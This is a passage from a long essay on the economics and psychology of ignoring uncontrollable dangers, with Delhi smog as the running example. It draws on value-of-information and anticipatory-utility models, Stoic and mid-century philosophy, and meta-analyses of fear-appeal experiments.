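In the example, suppose that complete knowledge still costs 4 and that partial knowledge costs proportionately less. She should then ignore the danger completely if e is below about 0.46. At e = 0.5, where following all the news was a waste, she should follow it just closely enough to catch about three in ten losses. But she would lose almost nothing by ignoring the danger there too.

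People who allocate attention this way should attend more to things that vary more. In one of the models that Maćkowiak and colleagues review, firms give almost all their attention to their own costs and customers, which change a lot, and little to the wider economy, which changes less. A resident learns little from an air quality figure that stays in the same terrible range every day, which is one reason Bose reported for giving up the morning check.

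By the same argument, people should also neglect unlikely dangers, even ones they could control. In the model in *Lack of preparation for rare events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2018), people divide their thinking so that the expected loss from acting badly in a situation, multiplied by the probability of that situation, is the same for every situation. If a situation arises one day in a thousand, they accept a loss on that day about a thousand times larger than on an ordinary day. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt call such people "consciously unprepared". *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence* (Sundaresan, 2022) adds that people who sensibly ignored an unlikely event will be more uncertain after it happens, because they had never worked out what it would mean.

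Some evidence suggests that attention follows incentives. In a review, Maćkowiak and colleagues report that managers in New Zealand had more accurate beliefs about the economy if they expected to change their prices soon, and that people in a laboratory looked harder at a screen of red and blue balls when more depended on judging the colours correctly. But these studies did not involve anything frightening. The reviewers also describe investors who log in to their accounts less when the stock market is volatile, although volatility gives them more to learn. They suspect that these investors are avoiding bad news.

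### Rational ignorance and rational irrationality

Anthony Downs applied similar reasoning to voters in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election. Voting correctly is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she has no selfish reason to spend an evening comparing policies. Staying uninformed for this reason is called rational ignorance.

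Politicians can respond to voters' inattention in ways that make matters worse. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a model in which voters follow only the issues in which they have a large personal stake. Politicians then promise benefits to particular groups and spend too little on public goods that help everyone a little. Clean air is a public good, although in Delhi it would help each resident more than a little.

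Bryan Caplan went further in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). A shopper who is wrong about fruit ends up with bad fruit, but a voter gets the same trade policy whether or not she is right about it. Since her error does her no harm, she can believe whatever she enjoys believing, which Caplan calls rational irrationality. Unlike a rationally ignorant voter, who knows that she knows little, a rationally irrational voter may be confident, and her errors will lean towards whatever she finds pleasant.

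Fear may make a reassuring belief attractive, and a person who cannot influence the danger loses nothing by holding that belief. Economic models that include anticipatory emotion can represent both influences.

Rational irrationality could also explain why people might ignore a real danger from AI. Someone with no influence over the technology gains nothing from judging its risks correctly, so she may adopt whatever view suits her friends or makes her sound clever. A shareholder in an AI company has a small financial reason to dismiss the danger, and that is enough if her belief doesn't affect the outcome. Even an employee of such a company who thinks her work raises the chance of human extinction by 0.001% may round that down to zero when her salary depends on it.

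### Epictetus, Lewis and Anders

The advice to stop worrying about what one can't change is much older than economics. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who taught in the first and second centuries, opens *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* by distinguishing what is up to us, such as our opinions and desires, from what is not, such as our bodies, property and reputations. He advises that when something outside our control troubles us, we should be ready to say that it is nothing to us.

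In *Discourses*, Epictetus describes travellers who torment themselves while waiting for a good wind. They keep checking its direction, although only Aeolus, the god who manages the winds, can change it. Epictetus contrasts them with Agrippinus, a Roman who went to his usual exercise and cold bath after hearing that the Senate was trying him. When he learned that he had been banished but could keep his property, he proposed dinner at Aricia, a town on the road out of Rome.

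Economists could agree with Epictetus that Agrippinus had no use for hourly news of his trial, but for a different reason. Epictetus held that banishment and death are not bad at all, because good and bad lie only in a person's own choices. An economist can think smog is terrible and still advise a resident to ignore air-quality readings.

Epictetus tells readers to keep death and exile before their eyes every day, rather than ignore them, so that they lose their fear of them. Someone who follows this advice thinks about uncontrollable dangers more than most people do, but calmly. Epictetus also saw that fear can make people seek information. In the second book of the *Discourses*, he says people visit fortune-tellers because they dread the future.

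Most dangers are only partly beyond a person's control. Epictetus gives the example of a sea traveller, who can choose the captain, the crew and the day of sailing, and should choose carefully. If a storm comes, handling the ship is the captain's job, and the traveller has done his part. By this reasoning, a Delhi resident should choose her mask and her vote carefully, and then stop worrying about the crop fires.

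In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, C. S. Lewis (1948) gives similar advice about nuclear weapons. He points out that everyone was already certain to die before the bomb existed, many of them painfully, and the bomb adds one more danger to a world full of them. If it comes, he writes, people should be working, listening to music or playing darts with friends, not "huddled together like frightened sheep and thinking about bombs".

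Lewis then considers a reader who fears for civilisation rather than for herself. He answers that the universe will eventually run down, so civilisation will end with or without the bomb. He concedes that passengers on a ship bound to sink would still care to hear that the boiler might blow up now, but thinks they would be less agitated than passengers who expected to arrive. A commenter on an online copy of the essay objects that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner makes a considerable difference. This objection seems right.

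The point about darts is stronger. Hours spent dreading the bomb don't prevent an explosion, and they take time away from things worth doing. This is true even for people who have some influence over a danger, once they have done what they can. Lewis does not discuss whether his readers could do anything about the bomb.

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), the philosopher Günther Anders gives the opposite advice. He tells readers to "have the courage to be afraid" and to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger warrants. He thinks people fear the bomb too little because their imagination cannot keep up with what they can build. They can repent of killing one person and perhaps imagine killing ten, but they can destroy a hundred thousand without difficulty.

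Anders also blames the division of labour. Because politicians and generals are officially responsible for nuclear weapons, ordinary people are not allowed to interfere, and soon conclude that they do not need to. If so, people may find a danger uncontrollable partly because they have accepted that it is someone else's responsibility. Anders thinks nobody is more competent than anyone else when it comes to the end of the world, so everyone has the right and the duty to raise the alarm.

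But he gives readers little to do beyond warning others. If Witte's model is right, people who become more afraid but have no remedy will mostly try to reduce their fear, so his advice could produce the indifference he complains of.

### Small chances and many people

Downs's voter ignores politics because she counts only the $10,000 she would gain herself. Suppose she also cares about other people, and the better candidate would spare 100 million of them a serious harm. A one-in-ten-million chance of bringing that about spares ten people on average, and most people would give up several evenings to spare ten people a serious harm for certain.

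The figure of ten people is the value of voting for the better candidate instead of the worse one, and following the news only makes a vote for the better one more likely. If reading raises a voter's chance of choosing the better candidate from 50% to 60%, the reading is worth a tenth as much, or one person, which is still a lot for a few hours.

The same calculation applies to the AI company's employee, whose 0.001% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive works out to an average of 80,000 deaths. She can round this to zero only if she ignores everyone except herself and those close to her.

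One reply is that the chance of a single vote deciding an election is often much smaller. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that in the 2008 US presidential election it was about one in ten million in a few closely fought states, but one in 60 million on average. In a safe seat it may be close to zero. Voters may also be wrong about which candidate would help, and reading more does not always correct them.

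A stronger reply to the conscientious voter is that the calculation applies to too many subjects. War, disease, pollution and poverty all affect millions of people, and she cannot follow them all. So the calculation gives her a reason to choose a subject where she can do the most good and follow it closely, but she would still tune out most public dangers.

Philosophers disagree about whether a single contribution to a large effort makes any difference. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagines a shop that orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers change nothing by buying a chicken, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the shop's orders.

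Pollution is a harder case, because no one can detect the effect of one car's exhaust. Kagan argues that if the exhaust from a million cars makes someone feel worse, then at some point one more car's exhaust must have made a difference she could notice. If nobody knows which car it was, every driver runs a small risk of causing that difference.

Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that there need not be an exact point at which someone starts to feel worse. "Feeling worse" is vague, just as "heap" is, and nobody can name the grain of sand whose removal stops a pile from being a heap. *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) offers a different reason to contribute. Nefsky argues there that an act can help bring about an outcome, even if it makes no difference by itself, as long as the outcome might fail to happen partly because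 too few people act that way.

On Nefsky's view, a Delhi resident has a reason to join a protest if the air might stay dirty partly for lack of protesters. She has no such reason if the government is certain to refuse or has already decided to clean up. A value-of-information calculation includes only differences in outcome, so it leaves out this kind of reason. She may therefore need some news about the smog to know whether the outcome is still undecided, even if the calculated value of that news is almost zero.

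### When everyone sensibly looks away

Suppose a city has a million residents, and the government will clean the air if half of them follow the smog problem. Each resident loses 4 units of well-being by following it and would gain 50 from clean air. If hardly anyone else is following the problem, one more person changes nothing, so each resident sensibly ignores it. As a result, each ends up 46 units worse off than if they had all paid attention.

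How much attention the problem deserves therefore depends on what others do. If almost half the city was already following it, one more resident might well change the outcome. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a similar effect among firms, each of which ignores the wider economy partly because the others do. Campaigners may need to persuade people that others are paying attention, which is a matter of collective efficacy, before more facts about smog will help.

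In an earlier version of their work on rare events, Mackowiak and Wiederholt find that people are unprepared for situations that are improbable, require a response unrelated to what they normally do, and make acting more worthwhile when others act the same way. They also work out when society would benefit from people thinking harder about such events. In the published version, people prepare even less when limited liability lets them pass part of a loss to others.

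A defender of tuning out can accept all of this and still hold that each resident is right to ignore the smog, given what everyone else is doing. On this view, the remedy is to change the situation they face, for example by paying a few people to watch. The readings are useful to a scientist at a monitoring station or an insurer pricing health policies, and the other residents could ignore the smog until one of these people raised the alarm.

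Leaving a danger to the authorities works only if someone also checks that they are monitoring it. When Delhi's air-quality readings went missing on Diwali night, residents who had relied on the authorities had to wait nearly a day for the data.

### Planning around a danger

People can sometimes prepare for a danger they can't change. Someone who learns that she has an untreatable illness and about five years to live might retire early, move closer to her children and make a will. These steps would reduce the harm the illness does to her, so e is above zero. Many dangers that look uncontrollable allow similar planning.

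The value of planning for a danger depends on how much the danger would change a person's plans. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that many people who think AI may soon kill everyone suppress the thought and live as if the risk did not exist. He thinks this "leaves value on the table" but protects them from despair and from ruining their finances.

Mowshowitz advises people to live mostly as they otherwise would. He thinks they should keep saving, have children if they want them, and avoid debt they don't intend to repay, other than a mortgage, because a normal future may still arrive and they will be in trouble if they haven't prepared for it. He recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't save for retirement because they doubted they would live that long. He thinks their view was perhaps not so crazy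 given what they knew, but that a small, real risk of nuclear war should not radically change people's lives unless their actions affect that risk.

If he is right, most people have only a weak reason to follow such a danger for the sake of planning. A person who would save and have children whether or not she took the danger seriously gains little from studying it. A fatal illness with a likely date of death is different, because it removes the normal future she would otherwise prepare for. The RAND staff knew far more about nuclear war than most people, but they would have planned better for old age if they had thought less about the war.

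### How often to look

A person can't know that she has no control over a danger unless she has looked into it. Someone who wrongly thinks masks are useless may never read that they work. How much control she has can also change after she stops looking.

Both problems are reasons to look sometimes, but not all the time. Suppose the danger in the worked example recurs every month and she has no remedy yet, but each month there is a 2% chance that one with e = 0.9 appears. Once it does, she loses 3 in every month she doesn't know about it, because the news would be worth 7 to her and following it takes 4.

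If a quick look counts as a loss of 1, she does best to look about every six months. Looking every month would make her total loss, from both the looking and the delay in finding the remedy, about three times as large. If the chance of a remedy is only 0.1% a month, she should look about every two years.

Economists find something like this among firms. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2018), in *Monetary shocks with observation and menu costs*, study firms that pay a cost to observe their situation, and use survey data showing that firms gather information infrequently. The travellers Epictetus describes are in a similar position. They need to know when the wind changes or they will miss their ship, but checking once in the morning would be enough.

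For most people, this is probably the most practical answer to the argument for tuning out. It saves nearly as much attention as tuning out does and removes the worst risk, which is missing a change.

### Wanting to know

Some people want to know the truth about a danger even if they can't use it. They may be curious, feel they owe it to the victims, or dislike the idea of living contentedly under an illusion. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point in 1974 by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He suggested that many would refuse to plug in because they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

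W. K. Clifford thought it was morally wrong, as well as undignified, to believe something because it is comfortable. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and lets it sail. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths. He adds that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Unlike Caplan's voter, the shipowner had control over the outcome. But Clifford extends the charge to people whose beliefs seem to affect nobody, because someone who gets used to believing without evidence becomes careless about truth and makes others careless too. If that is right, Caplan underestimates the harm false beliefs do.

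Valuing truth does not determine which truths a person should pursue, though. People ignore most facts without shame, and someone who values truth could spend her evenings on astronomy instead of air pollution. The duty to know seems stronger when the facts concern harm to people nearby or harm she contributes to. Even then, she can meet it by knowing roughly how bad the pollution is and whom it hurts, which takes an afternoon and a look at the news once or twice a year.

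## Economic models that count fear as a cost

A value-of-information calculation leaves out how a person feels between hearing the news and living through the event, a wait that may last twenty years if the news is about her lungs. Some economists have added those feelings to the calculation as costs or benefits. In their models, a person who refuses useful news because she dreads it can still be making the best choice for herself.

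In the standard theory, people judge an option by its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the theory to include the feelings people have while they wait for the outcome. In their model, a person cares about both what happens and what she expects beforehand. Her preferences can change as the event approaches, because by then most of the anticipation is over. A football fan might bet on her own team to make the week before the match more exciting, then wish just before kick-off that she had kept her money.

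In these models, whether a person wants to hear bad news depends on how her feelings vary with her beliefs. In the lecture *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, Caplin (2011) gives the example of an incurable degenerative disease that would begin in ten years. A test could tell her whether she will get it but couldn't help her avoid it. If bad news would hurt her more than good news would please her, the test would make her feel worse on average, and she should not take it. Caplin thinks this is often the case in medicine, where people can live with an average belief about their risk but not with a bad truth. Someone with the opposite feelings should take the test, even though it can't help her avoid the disease either.

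### Refusing news that would help

Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, asked when a patient would refuse a free diagnosis that would improve her treatment. In this model, her feelings today depend on the health she expects tomorrow. If she avoids the doctor, she chooses the treatment or lifestyle that is best on average, and may lose some health because it is wrong for her. If she goes, she makes the right choice, but the diagnosis suddenly raises or lowers her expectations.

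Suppose a patient's future health will be 100 or 36 with equal chance if she gets the right treatment, and her feelings today are the square root of the health she expects. If she gets a diagnosis, she feels either 10 or 6, an average of 8. If she doesn't, she has to choose a treatment without knowing her condition. If that lowers her average health from 68 to 64, she also feels 8. So she would give up as much as 4 points of health on average to avoid finding out.

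Suppose instead that her health will be either 70 or 66. The gap between good and bad news is a sixteenth as wide as before, but the most she would give up to avoid this diagnosis has fallen about 270-fold, to about 0.015 points. Almost any medical benefit is therefore enough to send her to the doctor. Kőszegi proves more generally that patients almost never avoid useful news that would barely change their expectations. A woman might therefore stay away from the doctor with a lump in her breast, but go readily about an equally annoying inflammation that is very unlikely to be cancer. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation predicts the reverse, because she has more to gain from treating the lump.

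The model rules out other kinds of avoidance too. If doctors can restore a patient to full health whatever the diagnosis, no diagnosis is bad news and she always wants to know. Fear can't keep her from precautions that need no diagnosis, such as washing her hands or wearing a hard hat. Under some further assumptions, she never chooses a bad doctor in order to learn less, because anyone willing to hear a vague diagnosis would prefer a precise one. Kőszegi expects health education to reduce avoidance when it teaches patients to diagnose themselves, since they then have less to fear from a visit, but it may increase avoidance when it teaches them to understand what the doctor tells them.

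Caplin's lecture includes an economic version of Witte's theory, in which fear can either encourage or discourage precautions. A precaution makes harm less likely but also keeps it in mind, so a Delhi resident who puts on a mask every morning thinks about her lungs every morning. Suppose her fear is the chance of harm multiplied by the attention she gives it. A precaution that halves the chance reduces her fear unless it at least doubles her attention. One that lowers the chance only from 20% to 18% makes her more afraid if it raises her attention by more than about 11%. As in Witte's theory, a more intense warning enlarges whichever effect the precaution has on her fear.

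### A model with perceived control in it

Balietti and colleagues built a model of the same family around perceived control. A bad event has severity Z, which the person cannot change. She can take protective action a, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). Her perceived control, γ, also runs from 0 to 1, and C sets the cost of acting. Her utility is

U = −(1 − γa)Z − a²C

The first term is the harm that still reaches her, and the second is the cost of protecting herself, which rises faster the more she does. Her best level of action is γZ/2C.

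She feels this utility twice, first in anticipation and then in reality. If she learns Z, she dreads and prepares for the true severity. If she doesn't, she dreads and prepares for the severity she already expected, but what she suffers later still depends on the true severity.

Suppose the smog will harm her by either 0 or 8, with equal chance, and C is 10. The table adds the loss she suffers in anticipation to her average actual loss.

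| Severity she expects | No control, stays ignorant | No control, finds out | Full control, stays ignorant | Full control, finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 8.8 | 6.4 |

For a person who can't control a threat, learning its severity brings an average of 4 units of dread and 4 of harm. If she stays ignorant, the average harm is the same, but her dread equals the severity she already expects. Anyone who expects a severity below 4 therefore prefers not to know.

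With full control, a resident who learns that the severity is 8 protects herself at 0.4 of the maximum, which cuts her loss to 6.4. If she learns that it is 0, she does nothing and loses nothing. Her average loss is 3.2, and she feels it twice. A resident who expects 2 and doesn't find out protects herself at only 0.1 of the maximum. Her poorer protection costs her 0.5 on average, but she saves 1.3 in dread, so she is still better off not knowing. The two effects balance for someone who expects 3, so only people who expect less than that avoid the news. In general, the cutoff is

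(E[Z] − kE[Z²]) / (1 − kE[Z])

where E means the average and k is γ²/2C. Because the formula squares γ, a little control changes little. At γ = 0.5 the cutoff is still about 3.8.

Optimists in this model avoid the news because on average it will be worse than they expect, and they would lose a comfortable belief. The news will on average relieve a pessimist who expects 6, and if she has some control, it will also stop her from protecting herself too much. Pessimists therefore always want the news.

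If the model leaves out anticipation, a person ignores news only to save attention, so she never has a reason to refuse news that takes no attention.

In the model, a more severe danger can also lead powerless people to avoid the news. If the possible harm doubles from 8 to 16, the cutoff for people with no control rises from 4 to 8, and the cutoff for people with full control falls from 3 to about 2.7. A powerless resident who still expects a severity of 5 would start to avoid the news, while someone who only wanted to save attention would have no reason to react. But if the resident hears that the danger is worse and her expectation doubles too, she goes on looking.

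People can't always refuse news, so Balietti and colleagues also model forgetting it through self-deception, which takes effort. Suppose the resident has learned that the severity is 8, and forgetting this takes 3 units of effort. With no control, she forgets if she had expected a severity below 5, and with full control only if she had expected one below 3. In the model, people forget only news that is worse than they expected.

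It is odd that the optimist in this model compares her options using the true average severity of 4, although she believes it is 2. If she fully believed 2, she would expect the news to average 2 as well, and would have no reason to refuse it. So at some level she must know that the news will probably disappoint her. Many people may be in that state, but they sound less like optimists than like people who suspect the truth and would rather not confirm it. This problem doesn't arise for Kőszegi's patient, whose beliefs are accurate. She refuses the news because bad news would hurt her more than good news would help.

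### Choosing what to believe

Balietti and colleagues take the resident's expectation as given. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, suggest where it might come from. They suppose that a subconscious process sets people's beliefs to make them as happy as possible over time, without their being aware of it. A slightly rosy belief cheers a person up straight away and hardly affects her decisions, so a little optimism nearly always makes her happier overall. Optimism is limited because very rosy beliefs lead to bad decisions. People also can't believe in outcomes they know are impossible, so someone can be sure that her lottery ticket will win, but not that she will win without one.

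This theory implies that people should be most optimistic where optimism does them the least harm, and a danger they can't influence is an extreme case. In the smog example, a powerless resident who could choose her expectation would choose 0, because dread doesn't help her. More surprisingly, a resident with full control would do the same if anticipation and reality counted equally, as they do in a simple two-period case from Brunnermeier and Parker. Her total loss would be 4 if she believed there was no danger and 6.4 if she found out. Control changes the best choice only if the harm itself counts more than four times as much as the anticipation. In that case, the resident with full control does best to find out, while the powerless one still does best to believe the air is harmless and never check.

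In 2013, Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey applied the idea of chosen beliefs to people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder. Many of these people decline to be tested. In the researchers' model, a person chooses her belief and decides how to act on it at the same time. Balietti and colleagues assume that she held the belief before she considered looking.

Researchers could tell these accounts apart by testing whether people become more optimistic when they lose control over a threat. They should if they choose their beliefs. If their beliefs come from elsewhere, such as a childhood in a village with clean air, losing control should change only which optimists refuse to look at information about the threat, and not what they believe.

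### Looking for bad news

In Balietti and colleagues' model, a pessimist looks at the news because she expects relief. Other people look for news they fear will be terrible. After the October 7 attack on Israel, many families tried to learn what had happened to their relatives, knowing the answer might be devastating. People also check the price of something they have already bought to see whether they lost money, although they can't undo the purchase.

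Both examples come from Tel Aviv University's *Why We Sometimes Avoid the Truth and Other Times Can’t Stop Looking*, which describes the work of Yaniv Shani and Marcel Zeelenberg, who wrote *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst*. Shani and Zeelenberg propose that a person asks whether she can bear the uncertainty and whether she can bear the truth. She looks if the uncertainty is harder to bear, and puts off looking if the truth is. *When ignorance is not bliss* (Shani, Tykocinski and Zeelenberg, 2008) had already linked the search for negative information to feelings of discomfort.

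We can add their idea to the smog example by assuming that not knowing makes the resident worse off. If uncertainty lowers her utility by 2, the cutoff for people with no control falls from 4 to 2. Someone with no control who expects a severity of 3 then looks for news, even though she can't use it and it will on average be worse than she expects. Dislike of uncertainty may also be why many of Miller's participants listened for a shock they could not avoid, although listening made them more tense.

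A medical test usually settles the question, but news about smog or a war rarely does, because there will be another reading or another attack tomorrow. A person who can't bear uncertainty might keep checking without much relief, and eventually find checking worse than not knowing. This is another possible reason for giving up the morning smog check in Delhi.

### What would count against these models

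A theory with two adjustable feelings can explain any choice after the fact. If the resident looked, she couldn't bear the uncertainty, and if she didn't, she couldn't bear the truth. Scott, in *Why We Sometimes Avoid the Truth* (*Discover* magazine), explains that in Shani and Zeelenberg's model the same person may switch from one to the other as stress, timing or the stakes change her emotional capacity. This is believable, but it rules nothing out unless someone measures her capacity beforehand. Caplin's model has the same weakness if economists infer the shape of a person's feelings from the choice they are trying to explain. The lecture describes becoming "obsessed with testability" and suggests eye tracking, physiological measures and self-reports as other sources of evidence, though it notes that such data are hard to use.

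Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, raise nearly the opposite problem, that the basic model explains too little. They show that it has several shortcomings in explaining odd attitudes to information if people follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. A person who follows the rule can't expect news to make her more pessimistic on average, because if she did, she would already be more pessimistic. So it isn't enough to assume that people enjoy good news and dislike bad news. Kőszegi's patient refuses because her feelings are lopsided, and the optimists of Balietti and colleagues refuse because their beliefs don't match the evidence. Each of these added assumptions makes the theory more flexible but could turn out to be false.

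It would count against Kőszegi's model if patients often refused tests for conditions they knew to be fully curable, or avoided trivial news as much as grave news. Researchers have to ask patients what they believe as well as observe what they do, because some people who put off screening for a treatable disease may not believe the treatment works.

Balietti and colleagues' model predicts that pessimists and optimists refuse news at different rates. In the control group of their Indian experiment, the rates did not differ, which counts against the model. Few pessimists or optimists refused the news, perhaps because an average figure for a whole district was too mild to frighten many people.

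A more direct test would reduce people's fear without changing how much control they have. Researchers could teach some Delhi residents a way to calm themselves, tell them nothing new about masks or purifiers, and then offer everyone the same free air-quality reading. The calmer residents should look at it more often if dread keeps people away, but not if people ignore the reading because they can't use it.

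## Experiments with frightening messages

Experimenters have more often tried to frighten people than to calm them. They show one group a stronger warning than another and compare how closely each group follows the advice. If Witte's extended parallel process model is right, people who see no remedy may take fewer precautions after a stronger warning than after a mild one. This result, called a backfire, would support emotional shutdown as the explanation, while no difference between the groups would fit rational deprioritisation.

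To test whether a frightening message backfires, researchers have to vary how serious the threat sounds separately from how effective the remedy sounds. Suppose they hand out four versions of a leaflet in Delhi. Two call smog a nuisance and two call it deadly. In each pair, one version explains that a good mask filters out most of the particles, and the other warns that masks do little. Everyone can then collect a free mask. Suppose 20% of people take one after reading that smog is a nuisance and masks do little. If 20% also do after reading that smog is deadly and masks do little, the stronger warning made no difference. If only 10% do, it backfired.

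Reviewers who pool such experiments express each result as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. At d = 0.3, the average person who got the stronger warning scores higher than about 62% of those who got the milder one.

### Six studies

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) pooled only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, as the four leaflets did, and measured behavior. In a 2016 post on the blog Sciencer, one of the three explains the strict criteria. Theory predicts that fear works only if people also become more confident that they can remove the threat, so a study that doesn't change their confidence can't show whether fear works.

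In the six studies, a stronger threat led people to protect themselves only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy helped only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). The effects of threat at low efficacy and of efficacy at low threat can't both be exactly zero, although the results seem to mean that a frightening message without a remedy does nothing. If the group with a strong warning and no remedy is at 0, the group with a strong warning and a remedy is at 0.71, and the group with a mild warning and a remedy is at 0.40. For both effects to be zero, the group with a mild warning and no remedy would have to be at both 0 and 0.40.

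The remaining group got a mild warning and no remedy. If the remedy made no difference after a mild warning, this group is also at 0.40, and the strong warning lowered people without a remedy from 0.40 to 0. That backfire would be larger than the benefit of fear when efficacy is high. If the strong warning had no effect on people without a remedy, this group is at 0, and the remedy helped by 0.40 even after a mild warning. This check is rough because pooled figures from different studies don't line up perfectly. It does suggest that "only had an effect" means the other two differences were too uncertain to distinguish from chance, which is unsurprising with six studies.

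### Two larger reviews

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) still included only experiments that varied how frightening the message was, but dropped the other conditions. The comparison group could see a milder message, a neutral one or none at all, and the outcome could be an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. It covered 248 separate samples with 27,372 people in total.

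On average, the more frightening message moved people in the direction it recommended (d = 0.29). The effect was larger when the message included an efficacy statement, which told people that the advice works or that they could follow it (0.43, from 92 samples), than when it didn't (0.21, from 154 samples). Even the lower figure is clearly above zero. This supports what Tannenbaum and colleagues call the weak hypothesis, that frightening messages work less well without efficacy statements, and contradicts the strong hypothesis, that they backfire without them. The psychologist Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the review, says of frightening messages in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

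The messages that came closest to backfiring mentioned death while asking people to give up something that makes them feel good about themselves, such as tanning. Their average effect was −0.11 across 18 samples, which could easily be due to chance.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also checked whether too much fear does harm. In the 21 samples where experimenters had used at least three levels of fear, the highest level worked no better or worse than the middle one (d = −0.05). In one of these studies, by Chu in 1966, going from moderate to high fear changed behaviour by 1.06 among people with low efficacy, −0.18 among those with medium efficacy and 0.36 among those with high efficacy. Witte would expect the low-efficacy group to do worst, not best. But this is a single old experiment, and the 21 results vary too widely, from −2.58 to Chu's 1.06, for any one of them to be strong evidence.

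A message that doesn't mention a remedy doesn't necessarily leave people without one. A smoker who reads only about lung cancer already knows that she could quit. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, therefore separated messages that don't mention efficacy from messages that deny it. One denial warned readers that people can catch HIV even when they use condoms. Another, in a message about seeking help, predicted that it would be hard to confide in a stranger. They counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes, and included only studies that described their messages well enough to classify. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, they found an overall effect of 0.31.

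Frightening messages that said the advice works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it works. Messages that undermined the advice did not reverse the effect. It was 0.23 when the message cast doubt on the advice (17 comparisons), 0.09 when it said the advice was hard to follow (10 comparisons), and 0.17 when it did both (8 comparisons). Of these three effects, only the 0.09 could not be distinguished from zero.

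Strangely, people who read that the advice doesn't work still followed it more than people who read a milder message or none. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may have written more persuasive text for the frightening version than for the comparison version, or that any mention of efficacy gets people thinking about what they can do. The denials were also fairly gentle, and someone who learns that condoms sometimes fail still has a good reason to use one.

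Telling people that they were capable of following the advice didn't help. The effect was 0.29 with such encouragement and 0.31 without it. Self-efficacy may still matter, because only one of the 84 manuscripts in the review had varied information about it on its own. Bigsby and Albarracín also summarise a 2014 review by Sheeran and colleagues of studies that tried to change how people judge a risk. Studies that raised only response efficacy had an effect of 0.38, compared with 0.98 for those that also raised self-efficacy. Encouragement in a leaflet may be a weak way to make someone feel capable.

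### How far the reviews agree

The table gives the effect of a more frightening message in each review. For Peters and colleagues, "with a remedy" means high efficacy. For the others, it means the message included an efficacy statement. Bigsby and Albarracín required this statement to say that the advice works.

| Review | Evidence | Effect with a remedy | Effect without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies of behaviour | 0.31 | not significant |
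| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples; attitudes, intentions or behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons; intentions or behaviour | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The reviews agree that frightening messages work better with a remedy, and they roughly agree on how well such messages work. They also give similar estimates of the effect of adding a remedy to an already frightening message. Peters and colleagues estimated it at 0.71, and Bigsby and Albarracín estimated it at 0.79 from the 19 comparisons in which experimenters had varied both fear and efficacy. The second estimate was much the same whether the message said only that the advice works or also that people could follow it.

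The reviews reach different conclusions about how frightening messages affect people without a remedy, partly because they use different definitions of that group. Peters and colleagues included only studies in which the experimenters had deliberately set efficacy low. In the larger reviews, most of the messages classed as having no remedy didn't mention one, but many of their readers probably knew of one anyway. Those readers would raise the average effect.

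Behaviour is also harder to change than attitudes or intentions. Bigsby and Albarracín note that Peters and colleagues found a non-significant overall effect of fear on behaviour, 0.11. That difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, since Tannenbaum and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they analysed attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to look for more information rather than tune out. But vaccination gives people a way to protect themselves, so these findings may not apply to threats they feel powerless to influence. Only one of the 54 studies checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, by Sato and Takasaki, a flipchart about tetanus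 worked equally well with and without the frightening material.

Even a message that greatly frightens people may not change what they do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments on drivers. Those who saw threatening messages reported far more fear than those who didn't (equivalent to a d of about 1.7). But in the 27 samples on driving safety that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was only 0.11, which could be due to chance.

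### Why a weaker effect is not a backfire

Researchers on both sides of this dispute accept that frightening messages do little for people who see no remedy. They disagree about whether such messages do harm, and the choice between the two explanations depends on that question.

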